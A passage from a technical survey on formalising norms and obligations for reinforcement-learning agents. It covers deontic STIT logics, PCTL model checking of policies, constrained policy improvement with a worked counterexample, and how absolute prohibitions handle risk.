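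For Plato's dilemma, the duty to help the child is a weak constraint at level 3, the duty to meet the friend for dinner is a weak constraint at level 2, and a hard rule excludes doing both. The solver returns a single answer set, in which the woman helps her child. The core does not allow an unfulfilled obligation, so the answer set omits the duty to meet the friend, and breaking that duty only adds a penalty. In defeasible deontic logic, by contrast, a broken duty remains in force. If the agent should apologise to the friend, the programmer has to add a rule to the encoding, which can use the missed dinner itself as its condition.

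Hatschka and colleagues tested the encoding on other standard puzzles. In Ross's paradox, a person has a duty to mail a letter. Standard deontic logic then derives a duty to mail it or burn it, which burning the letter would satisfy. The program does not derive this duty. In the fence puzzle, a cottage must not have a fence, any fence it does have must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The rule about white fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and treating it as an exception would make white fences acceptable. In the program, the exception for cottages by the sea lifts both the ban and the requirement that a fence be white. Inland, a white fence is better than a brown one but still violates the ban.

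When lesser duties can together outweigh a greater one, the programmer puts them all on the same level. If three duties have weight 1 each and a fourth has weight 3, fulfilling the three is exactly as good as fulfilling the fourth.

Hatschka and colleagues also used the encoding as a supervisor for Pac-Man, with 1,000 games per test. Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts, compared with 43 under the original supervisor, a difference that could be chance. The average running time fell from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds. They also report fewer violations of the vegetarian norm, but they compare their 1,000 games with the original supervisor's early batch of 100. In the original supervisor's later batch of 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts, compared with one under their supervisor.

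Their "weak vegan" game is a better test of priorities in a deadlock. The ban on eating the blue ghost is at level 3, which outranks the two norms at level 2. Those are a ban on eating the orange ghost, which lapses once Pac-Man has eaten any ghost, and a duty to stop for one move after eating. If the two ghosts trap him, he should therefore eat the orange one. In 1,000 games he ate 2 blue and 43 orange ghosts, compared with 13 and 18 when both were equally protected. He was allowed to eat some of the orange ghosts, so that number does not measure violations, but the fall from 13 blue ghosts to 2 is too large to be easily explained by chance.

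The method needs many constraints even for the ban on eating ghosts, because the programmer has to spell out which moves could lead to eating one from each relative position. Duties to maintain a condition, such as keeping a child dry, are harder still, since the agent may have to act against events it did not cause. The levels and weights also make every pair of duties comparable, but Hatschka and colleagues accept that some normative systems may contain duties that nobody can rank.

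## What does it mean for an agent to be obliged in a Markov decision process?

Supervisors, norm-guided learners and restraining bolts all start from norms that somebody has written down. Deontic STIT logics can instead derive an agent's obligations from how good the possible outcomes are. An MDP already assigns a number to every outcome, so an engineer could in principle derive the obligations from the MDP.

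### Moments, histories and choices

Nuel Belnap and other philosophers developed STIT ("sees to it that") logics to describe agents who make choices while the future is still open. A STIT model is a tree that branches towards the future. Each point in the tree is a moment, and a history is one complete path through the tree. Several histories usually pass through the present moment m. A formula is true or false at a moment on a history, written m/h, because "the robot will block a patient" can be true on one history and false on another.

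An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it. The actions available at m divide the histories through m into sets that do not overlap. When the hospital robot is about to leave the store room, there are three histories:

| History | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Short corridor, clear run | 10 |
| h₂ | Short corridor, the robot blocks a patient | 0 |
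| h₃ | Long corridor | 6 |

Taking the short corridor is the action {h₁, h₂}, and taking the long corridor is the action {h₃}. The robot can choose between these sets, but if it takes the short corridor, whether h₁ or h₂ occurs depends on chance.

An agent sees to it that A when A holds on every history in the action it takes:

m/h ⊨ [α cstit: A] if and only if Choice(h) ⊆ |A|

Here α is the agent, Choice(h) is the action that contains h, and |A| is the set of histories through m on which A holds. The "c" refers to the logician Brian Chellas. A robot that finds the short corridor clear does not see to it that the patients' way stays free, because its action also contained h₂, but a robot in the long corridor does. The operator can therefore distinguish a robot whose action guaranteed that the way stayed free from one that was lucky, which a step-by-step check for violations cannot do.

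With several agents, any combination of their choices at a moment must leave at least one history open, so no agent can make another agent's action impossible.

### Obligations from dominance

John Horty added obligations to this picture in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), without relying on expected values. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, sets out the resulting logic, dominance act utilitarianism. Each history h has a number, Value(h), that measures how good it is for all the agents together. Action K′ is at least as good as action K if

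Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for all h in K ∩ S and h′ in K′ ∩ S, for every S

where S is the set of histories that one combination of the other agents' choices leaves open. So whatever the others do, the worst outcome of K′ must be no worse than the best outcome of K. K′ dominates K if it is at least as good as K and K is not at least as good as K′. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it, and the agent ought to see to it that A, written ⊗[α cstit: A], when every optimal action guarantees A.

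Permission is the dual of obligation, so A is permitted when the agent has no obligation to see to it that A is false, written ¬⊗[α cstit: ¬A]. This holds when at least one optimal action leaves A possible. It corresponds to weak permission. The logic has no counterpart to strong permission because it contains no explicit norms that could have exceptions.

For the robot, the long corridor is worth 6, and the short one is worth 0 if the patient is in the way and 10 if not, so neither dominates the other. Both are optimal, and the robot ought to see only to what both guarantee, such as leaving the store room. Treating the patient as a second agent doesn't help, because which corridor is better still depends on whether the patient is in the way. The robot is permitted to block a patient, because the short corridor is optimal and blocking is possible there.

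A penalty for blocking cannot change this. With a penalty of c, the short corridor's outcomes are 10 and −c, and 6 lies between them however large c is. The probabilities make no difference either, so the robot would be free to take the short corridor even if patients stood there on 99 trips out of 100.

Still, there is a good reason to compare whole actions. Horty's earlier paper, *Agency and obligation* (1996), argues that what an agent ought to do is not the same as what ought to be the case. The robot takes the short corridor in the best of the three histories, so one could say that it ought to be the case that the robot takes it. But the robot can only choose an action that may lead to that history, and its duty should not depend on luck that it may not have.

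Horty's logic also has conditional obligations, which are determined by comparing only the histories that meet the condition. Shea-Blymyer applies this to the puzzle about cottage fences. Suppose having no fence has a value of 9, a white fence 8 and a fence of another colour 7. The owner ought to have no fence. Given that there is a fence, only the values 8 and 7 remain, so the owner ought to see to it that the fence is white. This contrary-to-duty norm follows from the order of the values, so it does not have to be added as a separate rule.

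The method fails when a fence is unavoidable. Every action then guarantees a fence, so the owner ought to see to it that there is one, which contradicts the ban. Likewise, if Pac-Man's every move ended in eating a ghost, he would have a duty to eat one. In defeasible deontic logic, his duty not to eat a ghost would stay in force, and he would be violating it.

### Obligations from expected value

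Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), keep Horty's tree and his rule for obligations but rank actions by expected value. The resulting logic is called expected act utilitarianism. An agent in this logic can see to it that a formula of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) holds, such as "with probability at least 0.9, the robot eventually reaches the ward".

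The short corridor's expected value is 9 and the long one's is 6, so taking the short corridor is now the only optimal action and the robot ought to do it. The robot also ought to see to everything else that this action guarantees, including that, with probability at least 0.1, the robot blocks a patient.

When an agent makes a sequence of choices, the value of an action depends on the best choice available later. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's worked example, an agent can take an action that yields 10 or 5 with equal probability, or it can move on to a second moment. There it can choose 7 for certain, or an option that yields 8 with probability 0.7 and 4 otherwise. The uncertain option has an expected value of 6.8, so the value of moving on is 7. The first action has an expected value of 7.5, so the agent ought to take it. Under dominance, neither opening action would be better than the other.

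This way of calculating makes it possible to turn an MDP into a STIT model by unrolling it:

1. The starting state becomes the first moment. Each later visit to a state becomes a new moment, so a state that the agent visits five times appears five times on that history.
2. Each possible run of the MDP becomes a history, which takes over the labels of the states along it.
3. Each action in a state becomes the set of histories that the action leaves open.
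4. The value of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards.

The quality of an action K, which corresponds to taking action a in state s, is then

Q(K) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · [ R(s′) + γ max Q(K′) ]

where the sum runs over the next states s′, R(s′) is the reward for entering s′, and the maximum runs over the actions K′ available there. This is the equation that Richard Bellman used to define optimal behaviour in MDPs. An action is therefore optimal in the STIT model exactly when it is Bellman-optimal in the MDP. (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also write the quality as a sum over histories of value times probability. That sum fails if chance intervenes at every step forever, since each single history then has probability zero, but the recursive equation still works.)

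The maximum in Bellman's equation assumes that the agent will act as well as it can later, which is often false while the agent is still learning. This assumption is the possibilist view in an old dispute about duties over time. Suppose the robot has a third route, worth 12 if it waits for patients at a door and nothing if it pushes past them, and suppose its faulty policy will make it push. Possibilists hold that the robot ought to take the third route, because it could wait, while actualists hold that it ought not to, because it would push. Horty's chapter *Strategic Oughts* (2001) analyses this debate by extending obligations from single actions to strategies, which give an action for every moment.

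Makarova and Abbas also use strategies. On their account, a learning agent has an obligation if following the optimal policy makes the content of the obligation true.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that two principles hold in expected act utilitarianism. First, if an agent ought to see to it that A, it has an action that guarantees A. Second, an agent never has both a duty to see to A and a duty to see to not-A. The woman in Plato's dilemma therefore cannot have conflicting duties. If taking her child to hospital has the higher value, she has no duty to go to dinner, and nothing in the logic explains why she should apologise to her friend. Expected act utilitarianism also lacks conditional obligations, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave to future work, so it cannot yet state a contrary-to-duty norm.

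### Objective duties and believed ones

The probabilities in an MDP are supposed to describe the world, but an agent has to act on what it believes. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) separates the two, using an example from the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient's stomach is empty. The chart mistakenly shows that the patient has not eaten for hours. The anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies.

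Giving the anaesthetic is worth 1 if the patient has not eaten and −1 if he has, and withholding it is worth 0 either way. The logic has three kinds of obligation:

- Objectively, the anaesthetist ought to have withheld the anaesthetic, because the patient had in fact eaten.
- Subjectively, she had no duty either way. This kind of obligation uses dominance over all the situations she cannot tell apart, and neither action is better in both.
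- On the basis of her beliefs, she ought to have given it. She thinks it nine times as likely that the patient has not eaten, so the expected value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use the last of these to explain why we should excuse her, even though she caused the death. The subjective obligation builds on *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, in which Broersen and Ramírez Abarca derive duties from the actions an agent can knowingly perform.

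Suppose a patient is already standing in the short corridor, out of the robot's sight. Objectively, the robot ought to take the long corridor. But if it believes that the chance of meeting somebody in the short corridor is 0.1, its belief-based duty is to take the short one. Expected act utilitarianism gives the same answer as the belief-based logic as long as the belief is right. If patients actually stand there half the time, the short corridor is worth 5, so the duty in the true MDP is to take the long one, while the belief-based duty is unchanged. A designer therefore needs the robot's beliefs to judge whether it is to blame, and the true probabilities to judge whether patients are safe.

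### When the reward decides the duties

The main objection is that these duties come from the reward for carrying supplies, and neither kind of probability resolves it. The robot ought to take the short corridor because doing so yields 9. A penalty above 30 for blocking patients reverses the duty, and doubling the reward for a clear run can reverse it again, although nothing about the patients has changed.

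A perfectly trained agent also cannot violate such obligations. Makarova and Abbas state that an agent meets its obligation if it acts optimally, and an agent that acts optimally for its reward does everything that every optimal policy does. An agent could violate an obligation only by collecting less reward than an optimal policy would.

In their defence, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that the obligations describe what a system is trying to achieve. They imagine a designer who checks that a nurse robot has an obligation to help a patient eventually, and is surprised to find that it also has an obligation to speed away afterwards with probability at least 0.4. The finding is useful because it shows what the robot has learned from her reward function, which she would presumably change. But "obligation" then means roughly "goal", and the robot's having such an obligation is no reason to think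 that it should speed.

Horty's own theory is less vulnerable to the objection. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen stress that in his framework the value of a history belongs to the whole group of agents and need not represent anyone's preferences. It could be the agents' total or average utility, or a measure that accounts for how fairly they share it. The problem arises in the fourth step of the translation, which replaces this value with the reward for one robot's task. Even so, a reviewer of Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* thought its utilitarian emphasis was perhaps its main limitation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that their own logic is "utilitarian" only in that it evaluates histories by utility.

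### A second reward for the norms

Makarova and Abbas respond by separating two rewards. The explicit reward R describes the agent's mission. The implicit reward R_d (d for "deontic") is the one from which the norms would follow. An agent that satisfies a norm is by definition acting optimally for R_d. Among the policies that are optimal for R_d, the agent should then choose the one that earns the most R. Norm-guided learning has the same structure, with the penalty for violations in place of R_d.

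If R_d is −1 for blocking a patient and 0 otherwise, taking the long corridor is the only optimal action under R_d, so the robot ought to take it, however large the reward for delivering the supplies. Using two rewards therefore answers the objection about the mission, provided that somebody can write R_d.

Makarova and Abbas doubt that rewards can always be chosen so that the best policy obeys the norm. Earlier research had shown that this is impossible for some norms in linear temporal logic if the reward depends only on the current state, and they suspect the same is true of PCTL. If so, values would have to be assigned to whole histories, not summed from rewards for single steps. The obvious way to assign them is to write a logical formula that picks out the good histories, but that formula is the norm itself. The values would then not explain why those histories are best, because they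 were assigned by judging which histories are best. As Makarova and Abbas point out, this conflicts with the basic premise of deontic STIT logic, that obligations derive from utilities.

A small invented case shows how quickly the circle closes. Suppose the hospital has four corridors, in which the robot blocks a patient with probability 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the norm allows a probability of at most 0.1. Let R_d be x for a trip that blocks somebody and y for a clear one. A corridor with blocking probability p is then worth

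px + (1 − p)y = y − p(y − x)

The three permitted corridors should all be optimal for R_d, so their values must be equal, which requires x = y. But then the forbidden corridor has the same value too, so no choice of x and y expresses the norm. The designer could instead give a reward of −1 for entering the forbidden corridor, but she would first have to compare each corridor with the norm, and R_d would only record the result.

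Makarova and Abbas never construct R_d. Their algorithm searches for a policy within the norms by treating the PCTL formula inside the obligation as a constraint, and they say that the proof of their main theorem does not use the purely STIT machinery. The designer therefore has to supply the norm, as with a normative supervisor. STIT logic is used to interpret the formula as something an agent ought to see to.

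### Obligations without values

Makarova and Abbas note that deriving obligations from a reward is natural but not essential, and they cite a deontic STIT logic without utilities that Kees van Berkel and Tim Lyon published in 2019. Such a logic can mark some of the actions at each moment as ideal. The agent then ought to see to whatever every ideal action guarantees. If taking the long corridor is the only ideal action, the robot ought to take it, whatever the reward or penalty.

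Someone or something still has to mark the ideal actions. A normative supervisor could do it, because it already computes which actions comply in each state. For the merchant who must negotiate when attacked, the two compliant actions, unloading and singing, would be the ideal ones. Both guarantee that he negotiates, so he ought to see to it that he negotiates, but he has no duty to unload in particular, because only one of them guarantees that he unloads.

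## Can a policy be checked against obligations and improved within them?

After choosing an obligation, a designer needs to know whether a particular policy satisfies it. Some obligations contain a probability, such as "with probability at least 0.7, the robot reaches the ward without blocking anybody". Watching the robot only gives an estimate of this probability, because a single trip neither satisfies nor breaks the obligation. If the designer has the MDP, a program can calculate the probability exactly.

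### Calculating the probability

Once a policy has fixed the action in every state, only chance decides what happens next, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. In PCTL the hospital's obligation is P≥0.7(¬blocked U ward), where U means "until", as in linear temporal logic. Let x_s be the probability that a run from state s satisfies the part in brackets. The standard method of model checking then works as follows:

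1. Set x_s to 1 in every state from which the run is certain to satisfy the formula, such as the ward itself.
2. Set x_s to 0 in every state from which the run cannot satisfy it.
3. For each remaining state, write the equation x_s = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · x_s′, and solve all these equations together.
4. Compare the result for the starting state with the bound.

In an invented example, the robot waits for a lift. Each minute, the lift comes with probability 0.5, fails to come with probability 0.4, and with probability 0.1 the robot ends up blocking a patient. If the lift comes, the robot rides to a corridor from which it reaches the ward with probability 0.9 and blocks somebody with probability 0.1. So x is 0.9 in the corridor, and at the lift

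x = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4x

which gives x = 0.75. The policy satisfies the bound of 0.7 but would fail a bound of 0.8.

The second step is needed because some policies loop forever. If the robot never left the store room, its equation there would be x = x, which every number satisfies. A search through the possible transitions shows that the robot never reaches the ward, so x must be 0. When one probability formula contains another, the program checks the inner one first and then treats the result as a new label.

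### Having an obligation and meeting it

In logics that derive obligations from values, a verifier has to check both whether the agent has an obligation and whether it meets it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first worked on this with self-driving cars. Their *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) translated part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety into Horty's dominance act utilitarianism, which compares actions without using probabilities. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a proposal from Intel's Mobileye division for rules that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) revised and extended the analysis.

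Several of the rules are harder to state than they look. The first is not to hit anyone from behind. If this means the car ought to see to it that no such collision happens, the obligation disappears once a collision is inevitable, because no action can then prevent it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas count this as an advantage, since the car's objectives update automatically. But it also means that, in the logic, the car violates no obligation at the moment of the crash.

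Under another rule, right of way "is given, not taken". A first translation obliged each car not to proceed unless all the others had given way. If a car is sliding on a wet road and cannot avoid proceeding, this becomes a duty to make all the others give way, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call unreasonable. They replaced it with a duty never to proceed without having been granted the right of way. The replacement does not seem to solve the problem, because "if not granted, do not proceed" is equivalent to "granted or not proceeding". The sliding car cannot avoid proceeding, so its duty is again to make sure that it is granted the right of way.

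The main criticism is that the proposal allows cars to cause accidents between other cars, because it does not hold a car responsible for them. The proof supposes that a car could either cause or avoid such an accident and does not refrain from causing it. In STIT logic, not refraining from something one could avoid is the same as doing it, so the car causes the accident. The proof applies only if the car's action guarantees the accident. A driver who brakes repeatedly and makes a pile-up more likely has not "seen to" the pile-up in this sense, although this sort of case motivated the criticism.

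The 2021 paper also gives an algorithm that checks whether a system has an obligation. For each available action, it computes the best and worst values of the runs that begin with that action. It discards any action whose best value is below another action's worst, then checks whether every run of the remaining actions satisfies the formula. For the hospital robot, it discards neither corridor. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied the algorithm to a highway-driving controller from earlier research.

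They also showed that obligations can change as the agent acts. An obligation to make something true at the next moment carries over to that moment if the agent acts optimally now, but may disappear if it doesn't. Checking obligations at the starting state is therefore not enough to determine what a badly trained agent will be obliged to do later.

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) extends the check to probabilities and whole policies. Value iteration, which computes the values in Bellman's equation by repeated updating, first finds the optimal behaviour for the agent's reward. Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then tests whether the PCTL formula holds under that behaviour. If it does, the agent has the obligation. Model checking the agent's actual policy shows whether the agent meets that obligation.

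Suppose the hospital wants its robot to have at least a 0.95 probability of not blocking patients on each trip. The optimal policy uses the short corridor, where that probability is 0.9, so the robot does not have this obligation. If the penalty for blocking is above 30, the long corridor becomes optimal and the robot has the obligation. A half-trained robot that used the short corridor would have the obligation without meeting it. More training could fix that, but it would not help if the reward did not create the obligation.

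### Moving a policy towards an obligation

The second algorithm in the 2024 paper starts from a reference policy and modifies it until it meets the obligation. The update uses gradients, which show how a small change in the policy affects some quantity. Small changes are possible only if the policy can randomise. Let θ be the probability that the hospital robot takes the long corridor. Then

- the probability of blocking nobody is 0.9 + 0.1θ, and
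- the average reward is 9 − 3θ.

The robot reaches the required 0.95 at θ = 0.5, with an average reward of 7.5. If it had to make the same choice every time, it could comply only by always taking the long corridor, for a reward of 6.

In a larger MDP the slope comes from the same quantities that the model checker computes. Suppose a policy takes action a in state s with probability θ and action b otherwise. Write Y(s, a) for the probability of satisfying the formula after taking a in s, and N(s) for the expected number of visits to s in a run. Then

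d x_start / dθ = N(s) · [ Y(s, a) − Y(s, b) ]

An action that is much safer in a state the agent hardly ever visits therefore makes little difference overall.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried a line search, an average gradient and alternating gradients. Combining the gradients of reward and compliance needs care. For the robot, the reward slope is −3 and the compliance slope is 0.1, so a plain average would push it back towards the short corridor. Rescaling the reward can also change the combined direction, a problem that fixed penalties share.

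Shea-Blymyer and Abbas ran the algorithms on a drone flying in wind, on 24 random gridworlds where they also used a shield, and on a 50,000-state MDP for cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole. They also checked contrary-to-duty obligations, which the 2022 version of the logic could not express. The cart-pole MDP is much larger than those in most tests of deontic methods, but it is an approximation, since the cart's position and speed vary continuously. They describe the approximations they use as accurate abstractions of neural policies, and the guarantees carry over to the network only to the extent that the abstractions are accurate.

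They claim that updating the policy is more transparent than changing the reward. In the hospital example, the designer can see that raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the reward by 1.5 points a trip. But the reward function has not changed, so under expected act utilitarianism the robot still ought to take the short corridor every time. The updated policy therefore violates that obligation in order to satisfy the hospital's.

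### Improving the reward within the constraint

Makarova and Abbas approach the problem from the other side. Their algorithm starts with a policy that already satisfies the constraint and tries to raise its reward without breaking it. It is a variant of policy improvement, a classic method that goes through the states and switches to a better action wherever there is one. The constraint has the form P≥λ(Φ U Ψ), and the algorithm begins with a policy that makes the probability of Φ U Ψ as high as possible. It then repeats the following steps for each state s until a full pass changes nothing:

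1. Compute the value of the current policy.
2. Compute x_s, the probability of satisfying Φ U Ψ, for every state by model checking.
3. For each action a, compute Y(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · x_s′.
4. Keep the actions with Y(s, a) ≥ λ. If success is impossible from s anyway, keep all of them.
5. Among these, pick the action with the highest Q-value, or with probability ε pick one at random.
6. If ε is 0, switch only if this improves the value. Otherwise switch regardless.

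Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that, with ε = 0, the algorithm ends at a policy that satisfies the constraint and is locally optimal, meaning that no permitted change in a single state would improve it. They tested the algorithm on two MDPs, with four and six states, and found the best policy for each by trying every possible policy.

| MDP | Constraint | Best possible value | Result with ε = 0 |
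|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | Reach a target, probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | Found the best policy |
| Four states | Reach a target while avoiding another state, at least 0.56 | 69.98 | Found the best policy |
| Six states | Reach a target, at least 0.3 | 78.71 | Stopped at 26.03 |
| Six states | Reach a goal while avoiding a hazard, at least 0.85 | 168.42 | Stopped at a local optimum |

In the third test, the algorithm ended with a third of the possible value, although its initial policy differed from a best one in only one state. Random exploration helped, but not reliably. Makarova and Abbas ran the last test 100 times for each of several values of ε, and the most successful value, ε = 0.4, led to the best policy in 42 runs. The theorem doesn't cover these runs. Each computation took a fraction of a second, but trying every policy in an MDP this small would also take a fraction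 of a second. The tests therefore don't show that the algorithm is useful for MDPs where trying every policy is impossible.

### A local test for a global constraint

The proof of the theorem relies on the claim that every switch keeps the constraint satisfied. The following counterexample, which is not from the paper, shows that this claim is false.

Suppose the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.5. Its only action at the start leads to a state s₁ with probability 0.6 and to failure otherwise. In s₁ it can choose a safe action, which always succeeds and gives a reward of 5, or a risky one, which succeeds half the time and gives a reward of 10. The initial policy takes the safe action, so it succeeds with probability 0.6, which satisfies the constraint.

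When the algorithm reaches s₁, it computes Y = 1 for the safe action and Y = 0.5 for the risky one. Both pass the test in step 4. The risky action earns more reward, so the algorithm switches to it, and the overall probability of success falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The only action in the start state now has Y = 0.3, so no action passes the test there. In s₁, both actions still pass and the risky one still gives more reward. The algorithm therefore ends with a policy that violates the constraint.

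The mistake is to compare the probability of success from s₁ onwards with a bound that applies from the start, even though 40% of runs fail before reaching s₁. The gradient formula accounts for this by including the average number of visits to s₁, which is 0.6 per run. The switch lowers the chance of success from s₁ by 0.5, so the total probability of success falls by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The test can also be too strict. If the start led to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to certain success otherwise, the agent could fail every time in s₁ and succeed in 60% of its runs. The algorithm would still reject any action in s₁ with less than a 50% chance of success. This may partly explain the poor result in the third test, where the best policy required a change in a state from which that policy never reaches the target.

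A simple repair would be to recompute the probability from the start after each tentative switch and undo the switch if the probability falls below λ. Every policy along the way would then satisfy the constraint, but the algorithm would have to solve one more set of equations for each action considered. The claim that the algorithm reaches a constrained local maximum still appears in the abstract of the conference proceedings version, published by College Publications.

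The closest published fix covers a different part of PCTL. In *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) prove that local conditions, in the form of inequalities on single transitions, can guarantee a global constraint if the MDP is first suitably enlarged. In the counterexample, such an inequality would give s₁ its own requirement q, with 0.6q ≥ 0.5, so q would have to be at least 0.83. Always taking the risky action would fail this requirement. An agent that randomises could still take it one time in three, since 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83, and would earn 6.67 on average in s₁ instead of 5.

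Ohlmann and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for what they call continuing PCTL. This logic can express several requirements to avoid something with a given probability, and it allows one probability formula inside another. It has no formula for "eventually", so it can limit how often the robot blocks patients but cannot require the robot to deliver a medicine. If some policy satisfies the formula with a little room to spare on every bound, the algorithm finds a policy that satisfies it. It does not look for the compliant policy with the highest reward.

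Checking a given policy takes one set of equations for each probability formula. Beyond this fragment, however, finding a policy that satisfies an arbitrary PCTL formula is NP-complete even if the policy may neither randomise nor remember the past, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Some formulas can be satisfied only by policies that both randomise and remember the past. Ohlmann and colleagues note that, for PCTL safety formulas in general, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always decide if a satisfying policy exists.

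## When may an agent take an action that might break a norm?

A designer who requires a compliance probability of at least 0.95 accepts a risk of up to 5% that the agent will break the norm. The norm itself does not specify how much risk is acceptable. "Do not block patients" forbids an outcome, but the hospital robot only chooses a corridor, and whether it meets a patient in the short one is a matter of chance. The hospital therefore has to decide whether the robot may enter the short corridor and what should happen if it enters and blocks someone.

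Whether the robot may risk a violation is a separate question from whether it commits one. Suppose the hospital accepts a 10% risk for urgent deliveries. The robot may then take the short corridor, but if it blocks a patient it has still violated the prohibition, because permission to take the risk is not a strong permission to block. Any duty that a violation triggers, such as alerting a nurse, then takes effect. A robot that drives through a crowded corridor with its sensors off and meets nobody has violated nothing, even though the hospital would not have allowed the trip.

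The Pac-Man supervisor uses what Neufeld and colleagues call a "cautious" model, which counts any move that could reasonably lead to a violation as a violation. Pac-Man therefore breaks the rule by stepping next to a scared ghost, even if the ghost then moves away. The supervisor still misses the violation in which Pac-Man and a ghost reach a power pellet at the same moment and Pac-Man eats the ghost. Neufeld and colleagues compare that case to an unethical act by someone who cannot recognise it as unethical. Norm-guided training uses the same rules to set penalties, so the learner receives the same penalty for a near miss as for eating a ghost.

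### Four rules for two corridors

The short corridor is worth 9 on average and carries a 10% risk of blocking a patient. The long corridor is worth 6 and carries no risk. Four rules that designers use give different verdicts on the short corridor:

| Rule | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: forbid any action that could break the norm | Forbidden | Which outcomes are possible |
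| Threshold: compliance probability of at least 0.95 | Forbidden | The action's risk |
| Threshold: compliance probability of at least 0.85 | Permitted | The action's risk |
| Penalty of c for each blocked patient | Permitted if c is below 30 | Risk and reward |
| Strict priority for compliance | Forbidden | Whether another action has a lower risk |

The cautious rule needs the least information, since the designer only has to know what can happen, not how often. But it treats a risk of one in 100,000 like a certainty. If the long corridor carried that tiny risk, the rule would forbid both corridors. If the robot also had to leave the store room, the supervisor would fall back on its score for the lesser evil. That score counts rules and ignores probabilities, so the corridors would tie, and the policy would break the tie by Q-value and pick the short, dangerous one.

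Strict priority handles this case sensibly because it still selects the smaller of two risks. But it forbids the short corridor whenever the long one is safer, even if the short corridor's risk is only one in a million.

A threshold lets an agent ignore negligible risks, but someone has to choose the number. Makarova and Abbas grant that a bound can look arbitrary (why 0.5 and not 0.51?). They reply that engineers often derive such numbers from component failure rates and a wider argument about what is acceptable in the system's intended use. That is a good answer for a lift brake but a weaker one for the number of patients a robot may inconvenience, since no failure rate determines how much inconvenience is acceptable.

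### Ten permitted trips

Under the hospital's threshold of 0.85, the robot may take the short corridor on every trip. But if it makes ten trips a day and patients turn up independently, the probability that it blocks nobody all day is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so it has a 65% chance of at least one violation.

If the hospital applied 0.85 to the whole day instead, the robot could take the short corridor once. A second trip would raise the day's risk to 19%, above the 15% limit. For all ten trips to stay within that limit, each could carry a risk of at most 1.6%, and for a hundred trips, about 0.16%. Whether one trip is acceptable therefore depends on how many others the robot makes.

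Of these rules, only the threshold can permit each of several actions but forbid all of them together, though the margin in Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO has the same defect. If none of ten trips can break the norm, the ten together cannot break it either. Expected penalties add up, so if one short trip is worth its expected penalty, ten such trips are worth their combined penalty. Strict priority minimises the expected number of violations, which also adds up.

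### The same choice in ethics

Philosophers met this problem when they asked how absolute prohibitions apply under uncertainty. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop him is to shoot him, but the person with the gun does not know whether he intends to kill them. Shooting him is permissible if he does, but if he is innocent, an absolutist holds that nobody may kill him, however many lives it would save.

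An absolutist could say that any chance of innocence rules out shooting. But the same rule would forbid all criminal punishment, because every conviction carries some chance of punishing an innocent person. The absolutist could instead allow shooting when the chance of innocence is small enough, say below 5%. Suppose two skiers threaten two different groups, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting each skier considered separately but forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8%.

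In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Michael Huemer extends the argument to every theory that gives some reasons infinitely more weight than others. If such a reason counts only when it certainly applies, it almost never counts. If it counts whenever there is any chance that it applies, it determines every decision, as it does for the norm-guided robot that never leaves the store room. If it counts only above some threshold of probability, some pairs of actions will be permissible separately but impermissible together.

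Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that prohibitions such as the one against killing protect individuals, so there is no reason to pool the risks to different people. On this view, one may shoot both skiers, since neither faces more than a 4% risk of dying innocent. For the robot, this means a limit on the risk to each patient. Ten trips with a 10% risk each would be acceptable if each endangered a different patient, but not if all ten passed the same patient's door. This seems right if the question is whether the robot has wronged anybody. It will not satisfy a hospital manager, because a limit per patient lets the number of blocked patients grow with the size of the hospital.

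In *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), Sergio Tenenbaum objects to treating a risky act as a forbidden act multiplied by a probability. On his view, doing something that might kill someone, such as driving to work, is a different kind of action from killing. A designer who agrees would write separate norms about taking risks, such as a duty to slow down at corners or to keep a metre away from beds. A supervisor can enforce these without any probabilities, since each concerns something the robot controls. But someone still has to decide how much the robot must slow down, and that decision will presumably involve probabilities.

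Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach argued in 2019 that absolute priorities are compatible with ordinary expected utility. One way to combine them is to cap the value of the lesser good. Suppose all the robot's deliveries together can never be worth more than 1,000, and blocking a patient has a value of −2,000. Then no number of deliveries justifies blocking somebody for certain, but a risk of one in 100,000 lowers the expected value by only 0.02, which is too little to keep the robot in the store room. The drawback is that each further delivery has to be worth less than the one before, so eventually the next one is worth less than 0.02 and the robot stays in the store room.

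### Limits on a whole run

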